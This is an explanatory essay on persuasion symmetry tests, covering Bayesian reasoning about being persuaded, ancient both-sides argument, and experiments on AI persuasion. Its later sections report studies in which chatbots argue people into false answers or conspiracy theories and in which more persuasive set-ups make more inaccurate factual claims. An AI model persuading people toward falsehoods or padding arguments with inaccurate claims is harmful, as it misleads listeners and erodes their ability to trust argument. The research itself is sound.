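# Persuasion symmetry tests: telling moral insight from rhetorical skill

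## What is a persuasion symmetry test?

A persuasion symmetry test compares how well the same advocate persuades when assigned to argue for a claim and when assigned to argue against it. The term covers a family of experimental designs and has no standard protocol. Researchers studying persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) often run such experiments because a chatbot will usually argue for whichever side it is told to. Most of these experiments concern questions of fact. Moral questions have no answer key, so people who hear a moral argument often have little to go on except how convincing they find it.

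Suppose an AI system talks with you for half an hour about eating meat, and by the end you believe that it is wrong. The next day the same system talks with your neighbour, who ends up believing that it is permissible. You may now know more about how farms keep pigs, and your neighbour may have heard a new argument about the moral status of animals. You can both check what you learned. But once you compare notes, neither of you can reason "it convinced me, so it is probably right", because the system also convinced the other of the opposite.

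Two people are a small sample, though. Perhaps you were already uneasy about meat and your neighbour grew up on a cattle farm, and the system pushed each of you the way you were leaning. Or perhaps it talked to you about factory farms and to your neighbour about backyard hens, in which case both conclusions could be true. To rule out explanations like these, the experimenter fixes one claim, randomly assigns people to hear the case for or against it, and recruits enough people to compare the results.

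### Three forms of the test

The advocate argues for a side, and the judge hears the argument and reaches a verdict. Either can be a person or an AI system. The assigned side is the position the experimenter gives the advocate, usually at random, whatever the advocate believes. Some questions have a ground truth, an answer that someone can establish independently of the argument under test. For those questions the experimenter can calculate a truth advantage, which is how much better an advocate persuades when the assigned claim is true than when it is false. If an advocate wins over 60 of 100 judges with true claims and 45 of 100 with false ones, its truth advantage is 15 percentage points. The same subtraction works for the meat question, but there nobody can say whether the difference favours the truth or just one of the two opinions.

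In the simplest form of the test, different judges hear opposite sides. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general fact, each with a correct answer. Participants, acting as judges, answered the questions and then discussed some of them, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot advocate that argued for an assigned answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. A preliminary group of 90 students got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so most judges could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers recorded whether each judge ended up on the advocate's side and how far the judge's confidence moved, since confidence can shift without a change of answer. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively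 convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the same models likewise argue some people into a conspiracy theory and others out of one. Researchers call a set-up with one advocate, one judge and no opponent a consultancy.

The lottery over sides matters because it makes the two audiences comparable. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9. The researchers then instructed a chatbot to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without telling the user which way it was pushing. Two people could discuss the same event with the same chatbot and be pushed in opposite directions, but their starting ratings determined the direction. Those who heard the case for a harsher judgement had started out more lenient than those who heard the case for a milder one, so a difference between the two groups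 could reflect the arguments or the audiences.

In another form of the test, each judge hears both sides in turn. Comparing each judge's responses to the two sides removes the effect of differences between judges. However, the order of the speeches can affect the result, because the second speech goes unanswered and the judge hears it already knowing the first. The usual remedy is to have half the judges hear the sides in reverse order.

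In a debate, two advocates argue opposite sides before one judge, and each can point out the other's mistakes. If one advocate is a more skilled speaker, that advocate's side will tend to win whatever the question. To control for this, the experimenter either has the same AI model argue both sides or has the advocates swap sides and argue again. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' beliefs before debates and consultancies on subjective questions, and found that models were more persuasive when their assigned side matched those beliefs. One side can therefore do better in a symmetry test because the advocate already favoured it, whether or not it is true.

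### Moral insight and rhetorical skill

Moral insight is the ability to reach correct or better-justified moral conclusions. Rhetorical skill is the ability to make a conclusion sound convincing, whatever it is. People tend to judge moral insight by rhetorical skill, and often they have no choice.

An experiment can measure rhetorical skill without measuring moral insight. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI and expert human persuaders argued for assigned stances on ten policy issues. Among listeners who began by opposing the stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a big difference in skill, but because the stances were assigned, it isn't evidence of which policies are good or whether the AI could pick out the good ones.

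People can also have insight without the skill to defend it. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes autistic people who usually cannot explain why they "stim", or make repeated flapping movements. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into admitting that the habit does them more harm than good, but they then stim away from that psychiatrist. Alexander thinks they have good reason to, since there are plausible neurological accounts of how stimming helps. His example is more practical than moral, but the same can happen with moral insight, as when someone sees that a scheme is cruel but loses the argument to the cleverer person who designed it.

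Moral insight and rhetorical skill overlap, which makes a symmetrical result harder to interpret. A chess master can defend a bad move to a beginner far better than another beginner could, because the master knows what a good reason for a move looks like. Similarly, an AI system that argues equally well on both sides of a moral question might have no moral insight, or it might have a good deal and be using it to build the best available case for the wrong side. In either case, feeling persuaded does not help the judge pick out the right answer.

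### Arguing both sides in antiquity

Greek philosophers practised arguing both sides long before anyone measured the results. The *Dissoi Logoi*, or "dual accounts", is a short, incomplete text with no named author or original title. Wolfsdorf's *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi* (2020) dates it to the first decade or so after the Peloponnesian War, which ended in 404 BC. Its writer first argues that good and bad are the same, because illness is bad for the sick but good for doctors. The writer then argues that they are different, because otherwise anyone who had done their parents good would also have done them harm. The section on justice follows the same pattern. The writer argues that deception is just, because it is just to hide medicine in your father's food if he refuses to take it, and a few paragraphs later argues against the view that this example was meant to support.

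The two halves often don't contradict each other. Illness can be good for one person and bad for another, even though good and bad are different properties. Both accounts can then be true, as with the factory farms and the backyard hens, and they only appear balanced. A symmetry test therefore needs a claim and a real denial of it.

The most famous performance of this kind is poorly documented. In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to petition the Roman senate. One was Carneades, the head of the Academy, the school Plato had founded. By tradition he gave a speech defending justice one day and a speech against it the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) warns that all the ancient sources are much later and that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether he gave the speeches at all. Carneades wrote nothing himself. The story comes mainly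 from a dialogue Cicero wrote about a century later. *The Embassy of 155 B.C*, a scholarly article on these sources, credits the Christian writer Lactantius with preserving parts of it. Lactantius lived more than four centuries after the embassy and was unsympathetic to pagan philosophers.

In one example from the speech against justice in Lactantius's *The Divine Institutes*, a man is selling a house that only he knows is infected. He is honest but a fool if he tells the buyer, and wise but wicked if he keeps quiet. In another, a shipwrecked man sees someone weaker clinging to a plank and must push him off or drown. Lactantius thought these arguments were so sharp that Cicero, who wanted justice to win, left them unanswered.

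Even if the lectures took place as described, they would make a poor experiment. The speech for justice came first and the speech against it came second, an order Cicero reversed. Lactantius also reports that Carneades collected the arguments for justice in order to refute them. If that is right, Carneades did not try equally hard in both speeches.

Members of the Academy argued both sides, often to find the truth and at other times to show that nobody was in a position to judge. The second purpose became central for Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second or third century AD, to whose works a later editor attached the *Dissoi Logoi*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that he saw scepticism as a skill, the ability to find, for any argument, a conflicting argument that is equally convincing. He called this balance equipollence and responded to it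 by suspending judgement, neither affirming nor denying the claim. Suspending judgement requires having considered arguments on both sides, so someone who has never thought about a question is not suspending judgement on it.

A persuasion symmetry test checks an argument by building the opposing case, which takes about a minute with an AI system, and seeing whether it is as convincing as the original. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, offers an older reply for sceptics who meet an argument they can't answer. He says that the theory being defended was already sound before the founder of its school was born, though nobody could see it yet. The opposite theory may likewise be sound now but undiscovered, so the sceptic should not assent yet. This reply works equally well against every argument, including the sound ones, because it relies only on the possibility of an opposing case,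 whereas a symmetry test requires someone to build one.

A second difficulty is that if sceptics train themselves to balance every question, the balance may come from the training and have little to do with the question. Sextus is careful here, perhaps more than his critics allow. He claims only that the opposing arguments appear equal to him at the time, not that they are equal.

### Tools that favour the side that is right

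If a skilled enough speaker could make both sides of every question equally convincing, argument would be useless for finding anything out. Alexander's earlier essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), uses the term "symmetric weapon" for a tool that works equally well for either side. Violence is symmetric because being right does not make anyone better at fighting. Emotional rhetoric is also symmetric, since it served both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Documentaries are too, since a health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man with cancer from asbestos whose life was saved by tobacco-funded research. Alexander writes that the right side can only "win by coincidence" with such weapons.

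An asymmetric weapon is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. Alexander's example is logical debate, in which the people who are right should be able to produce better evidence and better principles. Aristotle and John Stuart Mill also hoped that truth would have an advantage in argument. But Alexander claims this only for ideal conditions, with charitable, intelligent and wise participants. At a minimum, he says, two people who disagree must both want the conversation, stick to the subject, have no audience, and each accept that they might be the one who is wrong. A private conversation with a chatbot meets most of these requirements fairly well. An advocate with an assigned side fails the last one, because no reply from the listener can change the conclusion it argues for.

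A tool can also favour the side that is wrong. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki page on the rationality forum LessWrong, credits this warning to Davis Kingsley, and Alexander came to worry about something similar. If the arguments that are easy to follow mostly point one way and the hard ones the other, people who follow a debate only part of the way may end up further from the truth than they began. For example, he thinks that paying members of Congress and other senior officials a million dollars a year would cost about two dollars per person and repay itself many times over if it attracted slightly better candidates, but he expects to lose that argument on television to anyone who mentions single mothers on the minimum wage.

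If this is right, whether argument favours the truth depends on who is arguing, who is listening and how much the listener can follow. A persuasion symmetry test therefore examines a particular pairing of advocate and judge, and the result may not hold for another pairing. An AI system might argue equally well for and against a claim about the orbit of Mars to a class of ten-year-olds, but fail completely to persuade an astronomer of the false side. If the system did equally well arguing to you and a thousand of your neighbours that eating meat is wrong and that it isn't, you would know that people like you cannot find the answer by noticing which of its arguments moves them, but the question itself would still be open.

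## How much should being persuaded change your mind?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that other people's beliefs can be evidence, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence that a liquid is an acid. A weather forecaster's prediction of rain, for example, is evidence because rain tends to follow it. You can treat your own reaction to an argument the same way. If true conclusions usually convince you and false ones usually don't, being persuaded is a good sign that the conclusion is true. If you would have been persuaded either way, your reaction isn't evidence for the conclusion.

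### The arithmetic of being persuaded

Let *a* be the chance that an advocate persuades you when its assigned claim is true, and *b* the chance that it persuades you when the claim is false. To end up persuaded of something true, you need the claim to be true and the advocate to succeed. The probability of both is the prior probability that the claim is true (the probability you gave it before the conversation) multiplied by *a*. In the same way, the probability that you end up persuaded of something false is the prior probability that the claim is false multiplied by *b*. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

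odds after being persuaded = prior odds × *a*/*b*

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1, and odds of 3 mean a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, measures the strength of the evidence. If the advocate fails to persuade you, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.6 and you start with even odds. In 200 such conversations, half about true claims and half about false ones, the advocate would persuade you of 80 true claims and 60 false ones, so 57% of the claims you accept would be true. You would reject 20 true claims and 40 false ones, so 33% of the claims you reject would be true. Being persuaded should therefore move you from 50% to 57%, even if the conversation left you feeling certain. If *a* and *b* were both 0.8, you would accept 80 true and 80 false claims and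 reject 20 of each, so your belief should stay at 50% whether or not the advocate persuaded you.

How much you should change your mind depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so the truth advantage, which is the difference between them, can be misleading. Suppose one advocate persuades you of 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and another persuades you of 25% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Both have a truth advantage of 20 percentage points, but the likelihood ratio is about 1.3 for the first and 5 for the second. If you start at 50%, being persuaded should move you to 57% with the first advocate and 83% with the second. An advocate that persuades you less often can therefore give you stronger evidence when it succeeds.

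You learn more when a very strong advocate fails to persuade you than when it succeeds. If a system persuades you of 99% of the true claims it argues for and 90% of the false ones, being persuaded should raise your confidence in a claim from 50% to only 52%. If you start at 50% and remain unconvinced after hearing its argument, your confidence should fall to 9%.

In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) argues that *a* will usually be larger than *b*, because a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case for many false claims. If such cases are easy to make, dkl9 adds, "you're convinced by the wrong things." This seems right for ordinary arguers. But *a* cannot rise above 1, so if an advocate keeps getting better at defending false claims, *b* approaches *a* and the ratio of *a* to *b* falls towards 1. Only experiments can show how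 far today's AI systems have gone in that direction.

All of this is mostly useless for moral questions, because nobody can measure *a* and *b* without knowing which claims are true. But suppose an AI system persuades 70% of listeners when it argues that eating meat is wrong and 70% of similar listeners when it argues that it isn't. Assuming there is a truth about the matter, the true side's success rate is 70% whichever side that is, and so is the false side's. So *a* equals *b* on this question, and the fact that a typical listener was persuaded is no evidence for either side. If the rates were 80% and 60%, you could not tell which was *a* and which was *b*.

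### When the speaker chooses its side

So far the advocate has not chosen what it argues for. Most people who argue with you have chosen their side, and their choice can itself be evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the boxes and writes down which one probably has it. A clever arguer works for whichever box's owner bids more, and writes that this owner's box has it. Both might write the same thing, but the inquirer's conclusion depends on how the boxes look, while the arguer's is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid".

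Real speakers fall somewhere between the inquirer and the arguer. Let *q* be the probability that a speaker picks the true side. If a claim is true, the speaker argues for it with probability *q* and then persuades you with probability *a*. If it is false, the speaker argues for it with probability 1 − *q* and persuades you with probability *b*. The likelihood ratio becomes:

*qa* / ((1 − *q*)*b*)

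When a coin toss decides the side, *q* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*/*b*, as before. When *a* equals *b*, they cancel and leave *q*/(1 − *q*). The argument is then testimony, which is evidence only because of who gives it, and asking the speaker which side it is on would give you as much evidence as the half-hour conversation.

If a speaker picks the true side nine times in ten and is equally convincing on either side, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Starting from even odds, you should end up at 90% whether or not the speech persuades you, because the only evidence is the speaker's choice of side. If the speaker also has some truth advantage, with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, you should be at 92% if the speech persuades you and 82% if it doesn't. The 82% seems odd, since you found the case weak. The table gives the same calculation for other speakers, also starting from even odds.

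| Chance that the speaker picks the true side (*q*) | Either outcome, when *a* = *b* | Persuaded, when *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6 | Not persuaded, when *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 76% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% | 82% |

In the top row, the speaker usually picks the false side, perhaps because someone pays it to. You should then believe the opposite of what it argued, even if it convinced you.

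The value of *q* depends on both what the speaker knows and why it is speaking. Suppose an AI system picks the true side 90% of the time when it decides for itself, but in half of its conversations somebody else has set the side for reasons unrelated to the truth. If you can't tell which kind of conversation you are in, *q* is 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5. You can also set the side yourself without meaning to. If you ask a chatbot for the case against eating meat, *q* is 0.5 however much the system knows. If you ask what it thinks and it answers sincerely, *q* depends on how reliable its judgement is. If it takes whichever side you already seem to favour, it is only repeating your own opinion.

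A speaker that can argue equally convincingly for either side can therefore still be worth listening to. A good doctor could probably talk most patients into the wrong treatment as easily as the right one, but patients still do well to listen, because doctors mostly recommend treatments they believe in and have a record that others can inspect. There is no comparable record for moral questions, so you would have to estimate *q* from the speaker's motives, its training and how it does on questions whose answers can be checked.

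### Persuasion you could have predicted

Suppose you know before the conversation starts that the system will convince you. Then you learn nothing when it does. Yudkowsky calls the general principle *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and explains it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If the accused woman had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good life, that proved it too, because witches try to appear virtuous. If she was afraid in prison she was guilty, and if she was not afraid she was putting on a bold front. The accusers treated every possible observation as evidence for the same conclusion, and probability theory does not allow this. For any claim H and possible observation E:

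P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is your belief before you look, and the right side is the average of what you might believe afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The two must be equal, so if seeing E would raise your belief, not seeing E must lower it.

The earlier example fits this rule. With *a* at 0.8, *b* at 0.6 and even odds, you have a 70% chance of being persuaded, which raises your belief to 57%, and a 30% chance of not being persuaded, which lowers it to 33%. The weighted average is 50%, where you began. If you were certain to be persuaded, the second outcome would have zero probability, so being persuaded would have to leave your belief unchanged.

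The rule also sets a limit when you are only fairly sure of the outcome. Suppose you are 50% sure that eating meat is wrong, and you are about to talk to a system that argues it is. Nine in ten people like you come away at least 80% sure that the system was right. Your expected belief after the conversation is then at least 72% (90% of 80%), even though you are at 50% now. You should either raise your belief before the conversation, if you trust those people's judgment, or expect the system to push you further than its arguments warrant. If you start at 50% and have a 90% chance of reaching a particular level of belief, that level cannot rationally be above 56% (50 divided by 90).

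This limit applies to everything you take from the conversation, including the facts and the logic. A single conversation can still properly move you from 50% to 95%, because you might hear something you had no reason to expect. But you can't reasonably follow a plan that reliably moves you in one direction, and listening to a competent advocate with an assigned side comes close to being such a plan.

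### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and finding him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, found them obviously correct, and could not believe he had been so stupid. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds. He says he got out of this cycle by reading other crackpots, some of them nearly as gifted as Velikovsky. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike, and these theories could not all be true.

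Alexander had unknowingly run a rough symmetry test on himself. At most one of those four accounts of the Flood is right, so he could work out, without knowing any ancient history, that at least three of the cases that seemed practically proven to him were false. That meant *b* was high for him in this field, and since the mainstream rebuttals had also convinced him, *a* was high too.

He concluded that he should stop evaluating such arguments. If someone insists on telling him that the early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think, he will nod, say that it makes complete sense, and refuse to change his mind. He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with the case in which *a* equals *b*, where false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. In that case, he writes, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", so he should stick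 with his prior, which in practice is whatever professors of archaeology believe.

He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks less educated people are right to apply it much more widely, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking romantic partners could otherwise argue them into anything. He suggests that clever engineers may be overrepresented among terrorists partly because they have never been hurt by believing an argument they lacked the skill to judge, so when they meet a good argument for terrorism, they conclude that they should become terrorists. His only evidence for this is the finding that many terrorists were engineers, and he mentions a rival explanation.

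A law student commenting under the essay gives a moral example. When American states were passing compulsory sterilisation laws, people "from the supreme court on down" had what the student calls very convincing legal and scientific arguments for them. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent when the court upheld one of these laws in *Buck v. Bell*, and he wrote no opinion. Butler seems to have been right even though he never publicly answered the other side's arguments. The student admits that Butler may just have been lucky.

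Ignoring arguments can just as easily preserve a bad view. A young man who grew up among slaveholders and adopted Alexander's policy would have listened to the abolitionists and kept his slaves. The policy is good advice only for people whose views are already sound. Alexander recognizes this, noting that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

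The policy has another weakness on moral questions. People can defer to professors about ancient history, because the professors' methods have a record of getting things right. But experts in ethics also disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, so a listener who follows the policy mostly has to fall back on upbringing.

### Weighing the argument itself

The discussion so far has treated being persuaded as a single yes-or-no event. But a listener has usually heard premises, facts and steps of reasoning, some of which can be checked.

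When LessWrong readers discussed *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which Alexander published under his earlier pen name, Yvain, one distinguished between understanding an argument and merely being unable to counter it, and thought that only understanding should lead you to believe it. This reader was confident of refuting false arguments from much cleverer people by asking the right questions, as long as those people could not fabricate evidence. Another said that Alexander had only restated his ignorance of ancient history, and that people can learn to tell good arguments from bad.

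This reply could be correct even when the advocate is perfectly symmetrical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system persuades you of 70 out of 100 true claims and 70 out of 100 false ones. For 35 of the 70 true claims, its case depends on something that you could check and that would hold up. The same is true for only 5 of the 70 false claims. Being persuaded is not evidence either way, since the ratio is 70 to 70. But if you check and the case holds up, the ratio is 35 to 5, and you should go from 50% to 88%. If you were persuaded and nothing held up, the ratio is 35 to 65, and you should fall to 35%. All of this information was available in the conversations, and the symmetrical result shows only that you weren't using it when you decided what to believe.

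Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that a language model's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. Bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. So people appear to notice bad reasons, but a capable advocate can avoid giving obviously bad ones. A good case for the false side would then persuade people as easily as a good case for the true one.

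Checking every statement also isn't enough, because an advocate can mislead you with statements that are all true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but you don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and tells you truthfully that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

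The same true sentence should change your mind by different amounts depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker settled on those three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and you should be 89% confident that it does. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and you should be 6% confident. If the speaker wants you to believe the coin favours heads and will mention three heads whenever there are at least three, you have learned only that ten flips produced at least three heads. That usually happens even with a coin that favours tails, so you should be 59% confident.

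An advocate with an assigned side is like the speaker who wants you to believe in heads, so you should compare its case with the one you would expect it to make whether or not the claim was true. If a well-paid lawyer has a month to prepare and offers only two weak points, that is evidence against the client. If an AI system that has read most of what has been written about ethics gives you three good arguments, that is about what you would have expected even if the claim was false.

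Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake, dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. If you have been arguing about meat for years, you probably already know the best arguments on your own side. When an opponent tells you something new about slaughterhouses, you have no reason to assume they are hiding an equally good new fact that supports your side, so what they told you should count as evidence. Suspicion makes most sense when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

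### First-order and higher-order evidence

Should you go by the argument, or by what you know about your own tendency to be persuaded? Philosophers have debated a more general version of this question. They distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on the matter at hand, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how well you are likely to have judged the first-order evidence. In a murder case, the fingerprints are first-order evidence, and the discovery that you were drunk when you examined them is higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives an example close to a symmetry test, in which you realise that you would have had different religious beliefs if you had grown up in a different community. People in a symmetry test can likewise say that they would have had a different opinion about meat if the experimenter's random numbers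 had come out differently.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* explains that you appear to ignore part of your evidence whether or not you change your mind, so either choice seems wrong.

In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen argues that you sometimes have to set good reasons aside. He imagines taking part in an experiment on reasoning. The researchers ask him what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he answers with extreme confidence that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then they tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while feeling entirely normal. Christensen thinks his confidence should drop dramatically, even if he is among the other 20% and reasoned perfectly.

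Christensen can't settle the matter by looking at the puzzle again and seeing that he was right, because he could then reason that his answer is correct, that drugged people get it wrong, and that he must therefore be immune. He imagines having watched videos of other subjects who insist on exactly this while defending absurd answers. To take the drug's possible effect seriously, he has to "bracket" his reasoning about Ferdinand, which means leaving it out, at least in part, when he works out how far to trust himself. Someone who has just talked to a persuasive AI system may be tempted to reason in a similar way and think, "The argument was sound, so I must have got the honest version." The neighbour who heard the opposite case could think the same.

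Kelly worries about the other error. He considers two equally able people who have studied the same evidence. One is 80% confident in a conclusion and the other is 20% confident. On what he calls the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this makes the evidence irrelevant. If 20% was the correct response and the other person misread the evidence, it would be strange for both to have to move equally far. He thinks that in that case the person at 20% should move a little and the person at 80% a lot, because each still has the original evidence to consider as well as the disagreement.

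Kelly's best example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to a colleague, who examines it carefully and says it is unsound. She should be a bit less confident, but she has a genuine proof and recognises it as one, and Kelly says it would be hard to imagine stronger evidence for anything. If every mathematician she consults independently rejects the proof, she can no longer be practically certain, even though they are all mistaken. So a strong proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts but be outweighed by the doubts of enough colleagues.

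Christensen and Kelly disagree less than this suggests. Christensen asks for bracketing "at least to some extent", and Kelly agrees that learning about your own fallibility should lower your confidence. They disagree about how much credit you get for having reasoned well when you can't show that you did. Kelly admits that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly the same, but denies that this makes them equally good. That seems true as a judgement on the reasoner, but it is harder to use as advice, because someone who misread the evidence is also sure they read it correctly.

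When an AI system is persuasive, I think how much its argument should change your mind depends on whether you can check the argument in a way that the system's skill doesn't affect.

 

Suppose the system tells you that a sow in a gestation crate cannot turn round. You can look that up, and once you have, it doesn't matter how many people the system could have persuaded of the opposite. Kelly's view fits this case, because the first-order evidence is strong and you can recognise it. Now suppose the system tells you that a pig's pain matters as much as the same amount of human pain, and this seems obvious to you. You can't look that up. Your impression may be the product of skilled advocacy, and the same system may have made the opposite seem obvious to your neighbour. Christensen's advice is better here, and you should put much less weight on how the premise strikes you until you have tested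 it in some other way.

In one of Christensen's examples, a doctor learns that she has been awake for 36 hours and lowers her confidence in a diagnosis until she can recheck it. You can likewise recheck an argument by waiting a week, reading the other side, or seeing whether you still accept the premise when it leads to a conclusion you dislike. You can also hand the argument to someone else. Christensen points out that a friend who knows about the drugged coffee but didn't drink any can remain perfectly sure about Ferdinand, because the drug is a reason to distrust only the drinker's reasoning. Similarly, an argument that you are in no position to judge may still be good evidence for someone who is rarely fooled by false arguments of that kind.

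It also matters which arguments the listeners in a symmetry test heard. Kelly's disputants have all seen the same evidence, so if they disagree, at least one of them has probably misjudged it. When half the listeners hear only the case for a claim and half hear only the case against, they may all have responded sensibly to what they heard. Their disagreement then reflects the selection of arguments more than anyone's reasoning. If every listener hears both sides and they still split evenly, their disagreement is much closer to the kind Kelly has in mind, and gives each of them a better reason to doubt their own judgement.

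### Who decides which arguments you hear

The arguments you hear are filtered even when nobody is trying to mislead you. One LessWrong reader said he would probably lose a debate with someone who believes the Earth is shrinking. He accepts plate tectonics but has never looked up the evidence for it, while his opponent would have studied that evidence to attack it. Other readers added that unorthodox views with no good arguments attract few sane defenders, so the unorthodox views you come across tend to sound better than they are.

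AI systems could make this selection much more uniform. In *Sophistry on Steroids?* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society uses to discuss moral and political questions. Ideally it would be representative, with the main arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion. He compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom he calls arguers for hire. Making arguments used to take time and labour, and AI removes that limit. But only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable systems, so McKenna fears that a few actors could decide which arguments circulate.

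This is the coin example again on a larger scale. Suppose there are twelve equally strong arguments about some moral question, six on each side, and each one should double or halve your odds. Someone who started at 50% and heard them all would stay there. If a company's systems pass on all six arguments for one side and only three for the other, a listener who weighs each argument perfectly will end up at 89% for the first side. The listener's mistake was to treat the nine arguments as a fair sample of what there was to say, even though none of them was false. A listener who knew that half the arguments on one side were missing could correct for this, but people outside the company have little chance of finding that out.

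McKenna thinks the danger remains even if the companies mean well, and the earlier calculation with *q* helps to explain why. Suppose a thousand newspaper columnists each independently pick the right side of a question 60% of the time. The majority of them will almost certainly be right. A single company that picks the right side 90% of the time is far better than any one columnist, but the other 10% of the time it is wrong in every conversation. Real columnists copy each other, so their majority is less reliable than this example suggests, but their mistakes still at least partly cancel out.

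McKenna does not think AI needs to be unusually persuasive for this to happen, and he doubts it will ever be much more persuasive than people are. That doubt looks weaker since the experiment in which an AI system won over many more opposed listeners than expert human persuaders did. Ari Deller argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) that AI will instead become far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, and that this would undermine beliefs people form through argument in general. Philosophers call this undercutting. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, but you gain no reason to think it is some other colour.

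The damage could spread to arguments made without AI. Suppose human writers persuade you of 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so being persuaded by one should raise your confidence in a claim from 50% to 67%. Now suppose half of what you read comes from AI systems that persuade you of 80% of claims, whether true or false, and you can't tell which half. Across everything you read, the rates become 70% and 55%, so being persuaded should raise your confidence only to 56%, even when the writer is human and as reliable as before.

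## Are AI systems more persuasive when they argue for something true?

When the correct answers are known, experimenters can measure the likelihood ratio directly by dividing an AI system's success rate when arguing for true answers by its success rate when arguing for false ones. Researchers have tried this with conspiracy theories, quiz questions and reasoning puzzles. In some experiments, arguing for the truth gave AI systems no advantage, while in others they succeeded about twice as often when they did so.

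### What makes AI systems persuasive

AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that sound like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In these experiments, 19 language models argued for assigned stances on 707 political issues, in areas such as housing, tax and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

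The researchers tested which features of the AI most affected its persuasiveness. Bigger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Telling the model about the listener's background and opinions added less than one point. Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were about the same size but had different post-training, and their effects differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose a small model's replies raised that model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as that of a far larger commercial model.

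The instructions mattered too. The researchers tried eight, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking sympathetically about the listener's experiences. Offering lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Appealing to moral values did worse than the bare instruction. The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could look up. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between set-ups.

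Many of the claims were inaccurate, and the more persuasive set-ups tended to produce more inaccurate ones. The researchers had an AI system with web access check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it went from fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, a conversation would go from about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones to about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate.

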